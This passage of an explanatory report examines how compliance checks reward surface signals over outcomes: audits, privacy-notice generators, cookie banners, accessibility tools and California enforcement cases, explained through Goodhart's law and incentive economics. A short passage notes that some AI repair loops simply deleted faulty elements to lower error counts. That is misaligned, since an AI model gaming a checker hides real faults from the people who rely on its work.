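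Reviewing a single file is often not enough, because a copied report can look reasonable until someone compares it with another. If a reviewer sees signs of higher risk, the guidance suggests choosing several SOC 2 audits, often about five, from different partners at the firm and comparing them with each other and with the previous year's reports. A firm that does badly may have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed work. From June 1, the AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews early and help them choose which audits to examine.

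Five reports would have been enough to expose the pattern DeepDelver describes, if the description is accurate. The AICPA's concern predated that article, since its journal had already published a piece in February 2026 on how promises of "fast and easy" audits threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

Comparing documents will catch firms that copy carelessly, but it will be less effective against a firm that has a language model word every report differently, which would make 494 untested conclusions look like 494 separate judgements. A reviewer would then have to check the evidence, for instance by choosing a customer that closed its account and asking for the record of its data being deleted.

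## Do generated privacy notices and consent banners tell the truth and honour choices?

Generated privacy notices often leave out data that an app can collect, and many websites keep tracking visitors who refuse. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) studied 97,000 websites popular in the European Union. It found that 65.4% of the sites that let visitors refuse cookies probably collected data from people who had refused. The wording of notices and banners, like that of SOC 2 reports, is easy to copy, and readers rarely see the evidence that would confirm it.

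### Four tests of a notice

Suppose the furniture shop launches a phone app and uses a generator to write its privacy notice. The notice should pass four tests, but software can carry out some of them much better than others:

| Test | Question | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Can a customer open the notice? | Nearly everything |
| Complete | Does it cover every subject the law requires? | Whether each clause is there |
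| True | Does it match what the shop does with the data? | What leaves the phone, but not what happens afterwards |
| Understood | Do customers know what it means for them? | Only the length of words and sentences |

Many apps lack a working link to a privacy policy. In *Is It a Trap?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked up 99,194 Android apps in Google's app store in March 2022. They found that 15.7% had no privacy policy link and another 37.5% had a link that led to an error. Some of those links may have worked for people, because websites often block automated visitors with the same error messages. A store that checked only whether the developer had supplied a link would have passed every app with a dead link.

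The researchers managed to download 46,472 policies and judged 22.3% of them low quality, mostly because they were short. An app designed to help people with autism and other disabilities communicate had a 156-word policy that mentioned the phone's sensors without explaining why the app needed them.

Understanding is the hardest of the four to automate. Pan and colleagues used the Flesch reading-ease formula, which gives higher scores to easier text:

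score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Notices from all ten generators in the study scored between 30 and 50, so readers would need some college education to follow them easily. But a high score doesn't guarantee that readers will understand a notice. "We guard your data" and "We sell your data" both score 97, because each has four words and five syllables. To find out what customers understand, someone has to ask them questions, such as whether they think the shop may give their address to an advertiser.

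### How a generator writes a notice

Most generators start with a questionnaire. The developer answers questions about the app, and the generator uses the answers to choose sentences from a template:

```python
if answers["location"]:
    notice += "We collect your location to " + answers["purpose"] + "."
else:
    notice += "We do not collect your location."
```

The furniture shop's developer has never written code that asks for a customer's location, so answers no. But the app includes another company's delivery map, which collects the location and sends it to that company. The notice is therefore false, although the developer answered honestly. Even if the developer had known about the map, the notice could become false later if the shop adds an advertising partner and nobody fills in the questionnaire again.

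Generators can also introduce mistakes. Sun (2020), in *Quality Assessment of Online Automated Privacy Policy Generators*, tested several with sample apps. Some notices left out essential items, and others contained commitments that conflicted with the answers given to the generator. Sun blamed both faults on the generators' failure to analyse what an app does.

A code scan can catch some of what the developer misses. Zimmeck, Goldstein and Baraka, in *PrivacyFlash Pro*, found that notices generated from popular questionnaires often did not reflect apps' practices. They built a generator for iPhone apps that also scans the code for known pieces and matches them to the practices a notice should mention, so it would have a good chance of recognising the delivery map. The questionnaire is still needed because the app's code doesn't show how long the shop keeps an address or whether it sells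 its customer list.

A language model can write a privacy notice from a questionnaire, from code, or from almost nothing. *Automated Generation of Accurate Privacy Captions From Android Source Code* (2026) covers a fairly narrow task, describing how a piece of an app's code handles personal data, and the model has that code as evidence. A shop owner who asks a chatbot for "a privacy notice for a furniture app" gives it very little to work from. The model might add that the shop deletes inactive accounts after 90 days, because many notices contain a similar sentence. A template can include a false sentence only if its vendor wrote one, whereas a model can make up a new promise for each customer. But a good model could also ask the owner whether the app has a map, which a fixed questionnaire may not do.

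### What ten generators produced

Pan and colleagues estimate that up to 20.1% of the policies they downloaded came from the ten generators. Some policies contained a generator's name or web address, and others closely resembled samples the researchers had made with those generators.

To test completeness, the researchers invented an app that collects every kind of data and used each generator to write a notice for it. They compared the notices with requirements from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). They then examined notices that real developers had generated. The last column below gives the average share of an app's sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, that appeared in its notice:

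| Generator | GDPR requirements met, out of 8 | CCPA requirements met, out of 18 | Permissions mentioned in real notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iubenda | 8 | 14 | 15.6% |
| Termly | 8 | 15 | 60.3% |
| Privacy Policies | 8 | 16 | 40.1% |
| Terms Feed | 8 | 16 | 25.7% |
| Website Policies | 8 | 11 | 11.8% |
| Free Privacy Policy | 8 | 16 | 25.6% |
| App Privacy Policy Generator | 3 | 3 | Cannot list permissions |

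The first six generators advertised compliance with both laws. Their claim about the GDPR was accurate in a limited sense, because a developer who answered every question correctly would get a notice with all eight items. But the notices that developers actually made with these tools left out many of their apps' permissions. Iubenda's tool could describe all nine groups of permissions in the study and offered more help than most, yet its users' notices mentioned fewer than one in six, apparently because many developers never selected them. The main problem with Website Policies was that its questionnaire had no questions about most permissions.

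A checklist of legal clauses would miss both problems, because a notice can have a section on data collection that lists only half of the data collected.

The percentages do not directly measure how many notices are false. An app may use the camera to scan a barcode without keeping the picture. The researchers also searched for each generator's standard phrases, so they could have missed permissions that developers described in other words. These explanations seem unlikely to account for the whole gap, particularly for the tools below 30%.

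The most popular generator, App Privacy Policy Generator, was one of the least complete. It accounted for 72.7% of the generated policies, but its notices mentioned none of the seven data rights the researchers looked for, such as the right to have data deleted. It did not claim to comply with either law. It was free, required no account and asked few questions, and its notices had the best readability score of the ten.

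An automated analysis also found more contradictions in generated policies, with 26 in 200 compared with 15 in 200 others. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers had created 30 of the generated policies themselves. In one example, a general section allowed the sale of personal information under a certain condition, while the section for Californians said the company had sold none in the past year. A template that combines separate sections can produce this conflict unless something checks them against each other.

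The results are from 2022, and the tools have probably changed. Between May 2020 and January 2021, three of them had already gone from meeting 5 of the 18 Californian requirements to meeting 16. A vendor can add missing clauses for all its customers at once, but it cannot correct all their answers at once.

### Privacy labels in app stores

Apple's and Google's app stores also display short privacy labels, which list the kinds of data an app collects. Developers fill these in themselves, so a label can contain the same mistakes as the app's privacy notice.

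*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared Apple's privacy labels with how apps behaved. Among apps labelled as collecting no data, about 80% contained at least one tracking library, and about 69% contacted a known tracking company when first opened. This contact is good reason to doubt many of the labels, but it does not alone prove that a label is false, because that depends on what the app sends and what the company keeps.

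Comparing two documents is easier than measuring an app's traffic. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) compares Google's labels with the same apps' privacy policies, using a language model to extract what each policy discloses. This method can cover thousands of apps and catch developers who gave two different answers. But if the furniture shop's developer forgot to mention the delivery map in both the label and the policy, the two would agree and both would be wrong.

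A researcher could find the map by running the app on a test phone and recording where it sends data. But this test would not show whether the map company sells the locations, or whether someone at the shop emails the customer list to an advertiser.

### The path of a refusal

A consent management platform has to do more than display a banner. When a visitor to the furniture shop's website clicks "reject", the refusal should go through four steps:

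1. The banner offers a clear way to refuse and registers the click.
2. The platform stores the answer in the browser, often as a code that lists the purposes and companies the visitor has accepted.
3. The website keeps its tracking scripts switched off.
4. Any company that still receives data reads the stored answer and obeys it.

The third step is easy to get wrong:

```js
addScript("https://ads.example/pixel.js");
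showBanner(choice => saveChoice(choice));
```

The first line loads an advertiser's script before the visitor has answered anything. The banner then works perfectly and stores the refusal, but no part of the code connects that refusal to the script. The correct version waits for the answer:

```js
showBanner(choice => {
  saveChoice(choice);
  if (choice.advertising) addScript("https://ads.example/pixel.js");
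});
```

The platform's vendor can supply the banner, the storage and often a way to block scripts, but somebody still has to specify which scripts to block. If someone in marketing later pastes a new script into the site's template, it may run regardless of what the visitor chose.

Researchers have audited the first three steps. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) studied banner design. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) examined the answers platforms stored. *Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection* (Bollinger, Kubicek and colleagues, 2022) checked which cookies websites set, and a 2024 audit by Bouhoula and colleagues extended this to many more kinds of banner.

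| Audit | Websites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues | 680 in the UK with one of five common platforms | 11.8% met the researchers' minimum legal requirements |
| Matte and colleagues | 1,426 in Europe, 560 of them tested more closely | 141 stored consent before the visitor chose; 27 stored it after a refusal |
| Bollinger and colleagues | Nearly 30,000 | 21.3% set cookies despite a refusal |
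| Bouhoula and colleagues | 97,000 | 65.4% of those offering a refusal probably collected data despite it |

The first audit's minimum requirements were only that consent be explicit, that refusing be as easy as accepting, and that no boxes be ticked in advance. Nouwens and colleagues also tested different designs on 40 people and found that removing the refusal button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A shop could therefore report a much higher consent rate even if its customers were no happier about tracking.

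Matte and colleagues found that about 5% of the sites they tested closely recorded a refusal incorrectly. In the later audits, a far larger share of sites set cookies despite a refusal. The studies covered different sites in different years, but together they suggest that platforms usually record refusals correctly and that websites often fail to act on them. If so, a company that checked only its platform's log of choices would find nothing wrong.

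The larger audits rely on software to classify cookies by purpose, which can produce false positives. Suppose the software misclassifies 5% of necessary cookies as tracking cookies, and a law-abiding website sets five necessary cookies after a visitor refuses tracking. The chance that the software wrongly flags the site is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A regulator would therefore need to confirm a case by hand before acting on it.

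Auditors mostly can't check the fourth step, because it takes place on other companies' servers. They can see that a browser sent a refusal along with some data, but not what the advertiser did with either.

### Cookie notices and screen readers

A blind visitor has to find the banner before refusing anything. Clarke, Mehrnezhad and Toreini (2023), in *Invisible, Unreadable, and Inaudible Cookie Notices*, tested 46 of the UK's most popular websites in 2022. Sighted visitors saw a cookie notice on 35 of them. The researchers tried those 35 notices with two popular screen readers, NVDA and JAWS:

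| Result, out of 35 notices | NVDA | JAWS |
|---|---|---|
| The screen reader could read the notice | 29 | 34 |
| It read the notice first, right after the page's title | 20 | 22 |
| The notice worked by keyboard | 27 | 29 |
| Links or buttons made sense on their own | 5 | 11 |

Some notices trapped keyboard focus, so users could not leave them without a mouse. On the Daily Mail's website, the screen reader read out adverts before it reached the notice. Neither screen reader could read Reddit's notice at all.

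PayPal's website scored 100 in Lighthouse, but a screen reader user had to listen to the body of the page before reaching the cookie notice. This was not a Lighthouse malfunction, because WCAG does not require a page to present its cookie notice first. The researchers added that test because visitors need the chance to refuse early. They also judged links and buttons by a criterion at AAA, the strictest WCAG level. The low figures in the last row are therefore less alarming than the keyboard traps, which break a Level A criterion.

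The consequences of missing the notice depend on the law. European websites must ask before they use non-essential cookies, so a visitor who never hears the question should not be tracked. But the privacy browser Brave blocked at least one item, usually a tracker or an advert, on 43 of the 46 sites before the researchers had made any choice. Although Brave's blocklist is not a legal standard, the result suggests that missing the notice gives little protection. In California, a business can generally sell or share an adult's data until that person objects, so it can keep doing so when a blind customer wants to object but cannot operate the opt-out.

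Clarke and colleagues also surveyed 100 people in the UK who said they used assistive technology. One in five accepted cookies but would have preferred to respond differently. When the researchers asked an open question about problems with cookie notices, 59 people reported none, but 79 recognised at least one problem from a list. The most common were unclear options and being unable to leave the notice, each reported by 28 people. Many sighted people also accept cookies reluctantly, and the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the reluctant consent is due to inaccessible notices.

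This is usually simple to fix. A developer can put the notice near the top of the page's code and give it a heading, then use a style sheet to display it at the bottom of the screen. Screen reader users would hear it early, and sighted visitors would still see it in the same place.

### California's cases against the buyers

The FTC's accessiBe order penalised a vendor, but California has mostly penalised the companies that use privacy tools. The state's attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, which now calls itself CalPrivacy) enforce the CCPA.

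Honda used a cookie tool from OneTrust, a large vendor of compliance software. The tool switched advertising cookies on by default. According to CPPA's *Order of Decision* (2025), a visitor needed two clicks to refuse them, one on a switch and one to confirm, but only one click to allow them all again. California's rules require "symmetry in choice", so refusing must not take more steps than accepting. The order does not establish whether OneTrust or Honda chose the two-step design. A lawyer quoted in Privacy Daily's *Significant Honda Privacy Settlement Shows CPPA Enforcement Heating Up* (2025) said many companies use similar consent tools.

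Honda agreed to pay $632,500, but the banner was only part of the case. Under the order, $382,500 of that is for Honda's treatment of 153 people who tried to use their privacy rights, or $2,500 per person. For example, Honda demanded eight pieces of personal information from people who only wanted to stop the sale of their data. It also could not produce contracts with the advertising companies that received its visitors' data. Without such contracts, little obliges those companies to honour a visitor's refusal. Honda did not admit liability.

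The opt-out on the website of Todd Snyder, a clothing retailer, did not work for 40 days in late 2023. Customers who clicked the link to set their cookie preferences saw a banner that disappeared immediately, according to the decision quoted in Privacy Daily's *Menswear Retailer Fine Shows Calif Privacy Agency Looking Beyond Surface Compliance* (2025). The same fault stopped the website from processing Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that automatically sends each site a request not to sell or share the visitor's data.

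The agency decided that Todd Snyder would have noticed the problem if it had been monitoring its website, but the retailer had "deferred to third-party privacy management tools without knowing their limitations". The agency's head of enforcement added that a business using such a tool remains responsible. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Penalties Focus on Quality Checks, Web Design* (2025) reports that Todd Snyder had to pay $345,178 and change its practices within 90 days. The agency also objected to how the retailer handled privacy requests. Todd Snyder had asked some customers for a photograph of themselves holding an identity document, according to the law firm Hunton.

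The health publisher Healthline settled with the attorney general for $1.55 million in July 2025. The state alleged that Healthline kept sharing readers' data with advertisers after they had opted out, including article titles that could suggest a diagnosis. It also alleged that the site's cookie banner did not turn off tracking as promised. A reader who refused tracking on an article for newly diagnosed patients had good reason to think it had stopped.

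In 2026 the state brought cases over choices that worked only in part:

- **Disney** agreed to pay $2.75 million in February. It gave customers tools that seemed to opt them out "without fully opting them out", in the words of the law firm Cooley (2026). A switch in one of its apps applied only to that service or device, and Disney honoured a browser's signal only on the device that sent it, as Lowenstein (2026) explains.
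- **PlayOn Sports** agreed to pay $1.1 million the same month. It had sent people to opt-out tools run by advertising industry groups, which did not satisfy the law, according to JD Supra's *CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M for CCPA Opt-Out and Notice Violations*. The company had begun substantial repairs before it learned of the investigation, but still had to pay.
- **Polaris** agreed to pay $910,986 in November. The agency saw its "Decline All" button set off a Meta pixel, a small piece of code that reports visits to Meta, as De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*, describes. The company had also ignored signals from visitors' browsers.

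Other recent penalties are less relevant to consent tools. Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million because its app had no way to opt out, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million over claims that it shared visitors' data with advertisers without telling the visitors or letting them refuse, as Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* reports. A week later, CalPrivacy announced a $1.55 million fine against Hertz in *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

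Regulators choose their targets, and these companies settled, so the cases cannot show how often purchased tools fail. They do show that owning a consent tool is a poor defence when the tool does not work. A basic test can be easy, since anyone at Polaris could have clicked "Decline All" with the browser's list of network requests open and seen the pixel load.

Some of the remedies come close to outcome tests. Honda had to get a designer to test its privacy forms with users and recommend improvements. PlayOn has to scan its website every quarter to keep a full list of its tracking tools, according to Koley Jessen's *Lessons for Businesses From 2026's First California Privacy Enforcement Actions*. This scan would probably find the script that a colleague in marketing had added, but it would not show whether a refusal switches the script off unless someone also runs the scan after clicking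 "reject".

From January 2027, browsers must offer Californians a built-in signal that asks every website not to sell or share their data, as CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025* explains. With Global Privacy Control, the browser adds one line to each request:

```http
GET /sofas HTTP/1.1
Host: furniture.example
Sec-GPC: 1
```

This could help blind visitors in particular, because they could refuse once in the browser's settings instead of searching for a banner on every website. But the furniture shop's website still has to read the signal before it loads the advertiser's script, and the visitor will not hear any difference if it fails to do so.

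## Why do buyers keep choosing products that only satisfy the checker?

A blind customer sued BloomsyBox five months after the company subscribed to an overlay, and California penalised Todd Snyder even though it had a consent tool. Other companies still buy similar products, probably because a bank, a large customer or a worried lawyer asks them for a pass and the product supplies one. If the pass is misleading, most of the harm falls on the person served, who has few ways to make the buyer notice.

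Goodhart's law explains how a score can stop reflecting the result it is meant to measure, but we also need some economics to explain why buyers tolerate this.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Each involves a goal, such as a blind customer's ability to buy a sofa, and a measure that stands in for it, such as a checker's score.

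In the *regressional* form, the measure equals the goal plus some random error, so whoever picks the highest score also picks a lucky error. Suppose shops' true accessibility averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the checker's error has the same spread. If both are normally distributed, a shop that scores 90 will have a true accessibility of about 75 on average, because half of its 30-point lead is luck. PayPal's website may be an example, since it scored 100 in Lighthouse but made screen reader users listen to the body of the page before the cookie notice. The example fits only loosely, because a checker's errors aren't random and it misses the same kinds of barrier every time. One critic, in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, also doubts that the original law was about this form. The score is still useful here, since a shop that scores 90 is probably more accessible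 than average.

The *extremal* form occurs when a score is so high that its usual relationship to what it measures no longer holds. On the example page with 100 barriers, the checker detected 40% of them before the shop bought a product and less than 5% afterwards. But Manheim and Garrabrant apply this term only to choosing among things that already exist, and the product changed the page. Vigo and colleagues' finding that checkers agree less about good websites than about bad ones fits that definition more closely.

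In the *causal* form, someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest version metric manipulation, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. A script that copies file names into alt text raises a checker's score in the same way. This requires no intent to deceive, because the shop's owner may sincerely believe that the pictures now have descriptions. Overlays fit this pattern less exactly because some of the descriptions they add are correct, so the score becomes less informative but not meaningless.

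The *adversarial* form involves someone with different aims who knows what the measure is. One example is an early attempt to automate privacy choices. Websites could describe their use of cookies in a short code, which Internet Explorer read to decide whether to block the cookies. In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected these codes from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176. About 98% of the faulty codes still got the cookies past the browser's default settings, because the browser looked only for combinations that indicated bad practices and ignored anything it did not recognise. Amazon's entire code was "AMZN", and Facebook's had been "HONK" the year before.

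Not every error was an attempt to cheat. Some were typing mistakes, and 2,756 sites used an invalid code that Microsoft's own support pages recommended to work around a browser fault. Leon and colleagues concluded that most of the errors came from people trying to avoid the filter, but they inferred this motive mainly from patterns in the codes.

A misleading measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when very large gaps are not too rare. A shop's website plausibly meets that condition, because most alt text errors delay a customer by a few seconds, while one repair that disables the payment button stops the customer from ordering at all.

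### Paying for what the checker can count

A vendor may neglect the barriers that matter most because nobody rewards it for removing them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

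Suppose a shop hires a developer for two kinds of work. The shop can count the alerts the developer clears, but it has no way to measure how well the site works by keyboard. The developer takes some care over the keyboard even without a reward. If the count is exact, the best bonus for an extra hour's work on alerts is

bonus = A − k × K

where A is the value of that hour to the shop, K is the value of an hour's work on the keyboard, and k is the number of keyboard hours lost for each extra hour spent on alerts. If the count is unreliable and the developer dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero. With A at $60 and K at $100, the formula gives:

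| Keyboard hours lost per extra hour on alerts | Best bonus per hour on alerts |
|---|---|
| −0.2 (work on alerts encourages keyboard work) | $80 |
| 0 | $60 |
| 0.5 | $10 |
| 0.8 | −$20 |

In the last row, rewarding the developer for clearing alerts does more harm than good, even though clearing them is useful in itself.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, that when the unmeasured work is essential and effort can move freely between the two tasks, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed fee with no bonus. Keyboard access is essential in this sense because if nobody can submit the payment form by keyboard, perfect alt text will not produce any orders from customers who depend on the keyboard.

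AI repair loops fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fairly well, because the loop rewards only a lower error count. Some of the repairs that Fathallah and colleagues tested simply deleted the faulty elements. Overlays fit less well, because BloomsyBox already paid a fixed subscription, which is roughly what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for essential work that nobody can measure. The vendor's incentive to raise the score has to come from sales and renewals instead, if buyers judge the product by its reports. The model also assumes that people will do some useful work without a bonus, whereas a script does only what its vendor built it to do.

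One remedy based on the model is to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong rewards only for the first. A shop could pay a developer for each alert properly cleared and pay a disabled tester by the hour to try the checkout.

### The buyer cannot judge, and the user did not buy

Economists call something a credence good if the buyer cannot tell whether it was what they needed, sometimes even after using it. Car repairs are the usual example, because a driver who pays for a new part may never learn whether the old one was faulty.

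Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested four possible remedies in an experiment with 936 people who played buyers and sellers. A buyer had either a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller knew which. The seller could supply too little, supply too much or overcharge. The remedies had quite different effects:

| Rule or market condition | Effect |
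|---|---|
| Seller must supply enough to solve the problem | Large improvement in efficiency |
| Buyer can see which service the seller supplied | Minor improvement at best |
| Buyer can recognise a seller from earlier deals | Little improvement |
| Buyer can choose among sellers | Lower prices and more trade, but no gain in efficiency unless sellers must solve the problem |

The second row is discouraging for anyone who relies on monthly reports. A florist can see from a report that an overlay scanned the site and changed 200 elements, but not whether customers needed those changes. The last row resembles the market for card-security scans, where one service charged a sixth of what another did for the same technology and certified the shop with the same flaws.

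The comparison understates the problem in one respect. A buyer in the experiment who received too little lost money immediately, but a shop with a poor overlay may notice nothing. A blind customer knows the checkout doesn't work, though they didn't choose the overlay and can only complain, leave or sue.

People whom a product fails can complain, leave or sue, but all three responses are weak. Few screen reader users complain, those who leave give no reason, and some customers have nowhere else to go. A lawsuit does get the shop owner's attention, but the shop bears the cost first and may respond by buying another product. With privacy and security, the person served often does not know that anything is wrong.

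The experiment suggests that liability for poor results would help more than better reports would. But the experiment imposed that liability perfectly, with no lawyers, delays or disputed evidence. BloomsyBox is seeking something similar in its suit against UserWay, which has already taken more than two years.

### Who buys a seal?

A weak certificate may also attract the companies that least deserve it, a problem economists call adverse selection. A careless website gains more from a badge of trust than a famous one does, and it will apply for the badge if the certifier asks few questions.

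Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this idea on the privacy company TRUSTe. The study used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and recorded what happened. The software entered a different email address in each form to find out which sites sent junk mail. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular websites with TRUSTe's membership list and that of a stricter rival, BBBOnLine:

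| Websites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 50 of 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 13,148 of 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 of 287 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. Edelman found the opposite for TRUSTe seals, which appeared on about 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The difference remained after he controlled for popularity and type of site, and among sites complex enough to have forms or downloads.

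Edelman attributes the result to lax checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on companies' self-assessments and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward, and none led it to require a member to change anything. The companies it certified also paid its fees.

TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that one of the four offenders Edelman had named was on its customer list only because of a database error. The first objection has some force. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so the study shows that members treated their visitors badly, but not that they broke the seal's terms. Edelman also disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The evidence in favour of BBBOnLine is weaker because it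 depends on only three bad sites and one of Edelman's regressions points the other way.

Edelman suggests that some visitors are slow to learn to ignore a worthless seal and others never do, which would give companies a reason to keep paying for it. TRUSTe's first members were respectable, and later applicants could benefit from their reputation. The share of untrustworthy sites on its full list, which included less popular websites, rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This trend is only approximate, because Edelman judged earlier members by their later behaviour.

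The seal may also have brought in more customers for the companies that bought it, as advertised. They could test this by showing it to only some visitors, and one property website reported more registrations. A company that renews a seal for this reason is making a sensible purchase, even if its visitors are wrong to trust it. Winning customers may also be the simplest explanation for why companies bought many of the other products, including the cheap SOC 2 packages that Delve sold.

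The FTC's later complaint against TRUSTe, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, covered the missed annual reviews and a false statement about TRUSTe itself. TRUSTe had required clients to describe it in their privacy notices as a non-profit. It became for-profit in July 2008 but kept recertifying clients whose notices still contained the old description. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The case supports Edelman's account of lax checking, but it does not test whether worse companies were more likely to apply.

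In 2017 TRUSTe paid another $100,000 to settle a New York case about children's websites. According to InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017), the state's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe's scans for trackers left out "most or all" of its customers' children's pages. When the scans found trackers, TRUSTe accepted customers' assurances that these were lawful. The scans would have been useful if TRUSTe had run them on the right pages and acted on the results.

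### The case for cheap checks

Automated checks are quick and find real faults. A free checker takes seconds and can run after every change to a website. In a test on Android apps, *ScreenAudit* (2025) found that about 73% of the problems reported by Google's Accessibility Scanner were genuine. The scanner detected only 31% of the known errors, but a developer who fixed everything on its list would remove those errors while wasting some time on false alarms.

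Many small firms could not afford much more. AudioEye's estimate of the manual work comes to $8,800 per website at $100 an hour. Thorough certification has also proved hard to expand. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applicants, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants. A looser check that reaches thousands of companies could do more good overall, provided it makes them fix something.

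The BuggyCart experiment shows that even poor checks can get flaws fixed. Rahaman and colleagues repaired only what each scanning service demanded, so every repair was due to a scan. Of the 29 flaws that a scanner could detect from outside, between 4 and 22 were gone by the time the shop passed. Cardholders were safer on every certified version of the shop than on the original, but the certificate did harm by hiding how many flaws remained.

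Evidence that checking helps disabled people complete tasks is less direct. Developers who used CodeA11y wrote much better form labels, but the tool also gave them help beyond a checker's alerts. *Beyond Checklist Compliance* (2026) cites studies in Argentina and Poland in which users identified barriers that technical tests did not fully capture.

Some researchers now add user tests to automated ones. *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025) included an evaluation with 15 screen reader users on the shopping site Mercari. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) combined three checkers with three blind testers, who tried tasks such as creating a recipe on AI-built websites. Groups this small can reveal a serious barrier, but they can't provide a reliable estimate of how many more customers would complete an order for every ten alerts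 a shop removed.

A check is most likely to help when it finds a fault that stops people and somebody repairs the cause. For example, an alert about an unlabelled card number field is useful because the correct label is obvious and a blind customer needs it to pay. The same alert does little good if a script fills the label with "text". The result also has to lead to further work instead of replacing it. A $50-a-month overlay costs a florist $1,000 over 20 months. The same money could pay a developer for eight hours to fix the worst faults that a free checker reports, with $200 left to pay a screen reader user to try to order flowers.

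Companies can also automate a check that is much closer to the result they want. This script, for the browser-testing tool Playwright, refuses tracking on the furniture shop's website and then counts requests to the advertiser:

```js
const trackers = [];
await page.goto("https://furniture.example");
await page.getByRole("button", { name: "Reject" }).click();
page.on("request", request => {
  if (request.url().includes("ads.example")) trackers.push(request.url());
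});
await page.reload();
console.log(trackers.length + " requests to the advertiser after refusal");
```

The script would miss an advertiser whose address nobody had listed, and it cannot follow data the shop shares from its own server. But if Todd Snyder had run a similar test every morning, the first run after its banner began to disappear would have failed because there was no button to click. The retailer could have repaired the opt-out that day instead of leaving it broken for 40 days.

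## What does this mean for evaluating deployed AI assistants?

A high benchmark score is weak evidence that an AI assistant helps the people who use it. In a trial with 1,298 people in the UK, three chatbots working alone named a relevant medical condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35% of cases, and did worse than people who looked for answers in their usual way. Other trials suggest that assistants can help, particularly if they ask good questions, but finding out whether an assistant does help requires testing it with real people.

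### The buyer, the grader and the tenant

An AI assistant involves much the same parties as an accessibility overlay. Suppose a housing association buys a chatbot to serve tenants who need to report a problem, such as a leaking ceiling. The vendor may show the association a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) or marks from an AI grader (a language model that assesses another model's replies).

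| | Shop's website | Medical chatbot | Housing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Shop | Health service | Housing association |
| Check | Automated checker | Medical exam questions | AI grader |
| Person served | Blind customer | Patient | Tenant |
| Outcome that matters | The customer can order | The patient seeks the right care | Somebody fixes the leak |

A housing chatbot might get full marks from the grader for politely explaining how to photograph damage, even if it never books a plumber.

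The comparison with overlays has limits because an overlay makes the same guess for every visitor, whereas an assistant can ask which room is leaking, switch to the tenant's language and explain why nobody can come before Monday. The tenant can also correct a mistake, which a blind customer can't do with a wrong label. An assistant may therefore do better in a real conversation than on a fixed list of questions, but it may also do worse, since the tenant might leave out an important detail or believe a mistake the assistant states confidently.

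*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, gives the example of someone who writes only "I feel dizzy." The best reply may be a question and a brief safety warning, not a long answer that covers every possibility. A grader that gave marks only for naming a condition would penalise the better reply.

Many people also choose their own assistant, so the buyer and the person served are the same. This removes one cause of the problems with overlays, but a patient who picks a chatbot may still be unable to tell whether its advice was right.

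### Medical decisions with and without a chatbot

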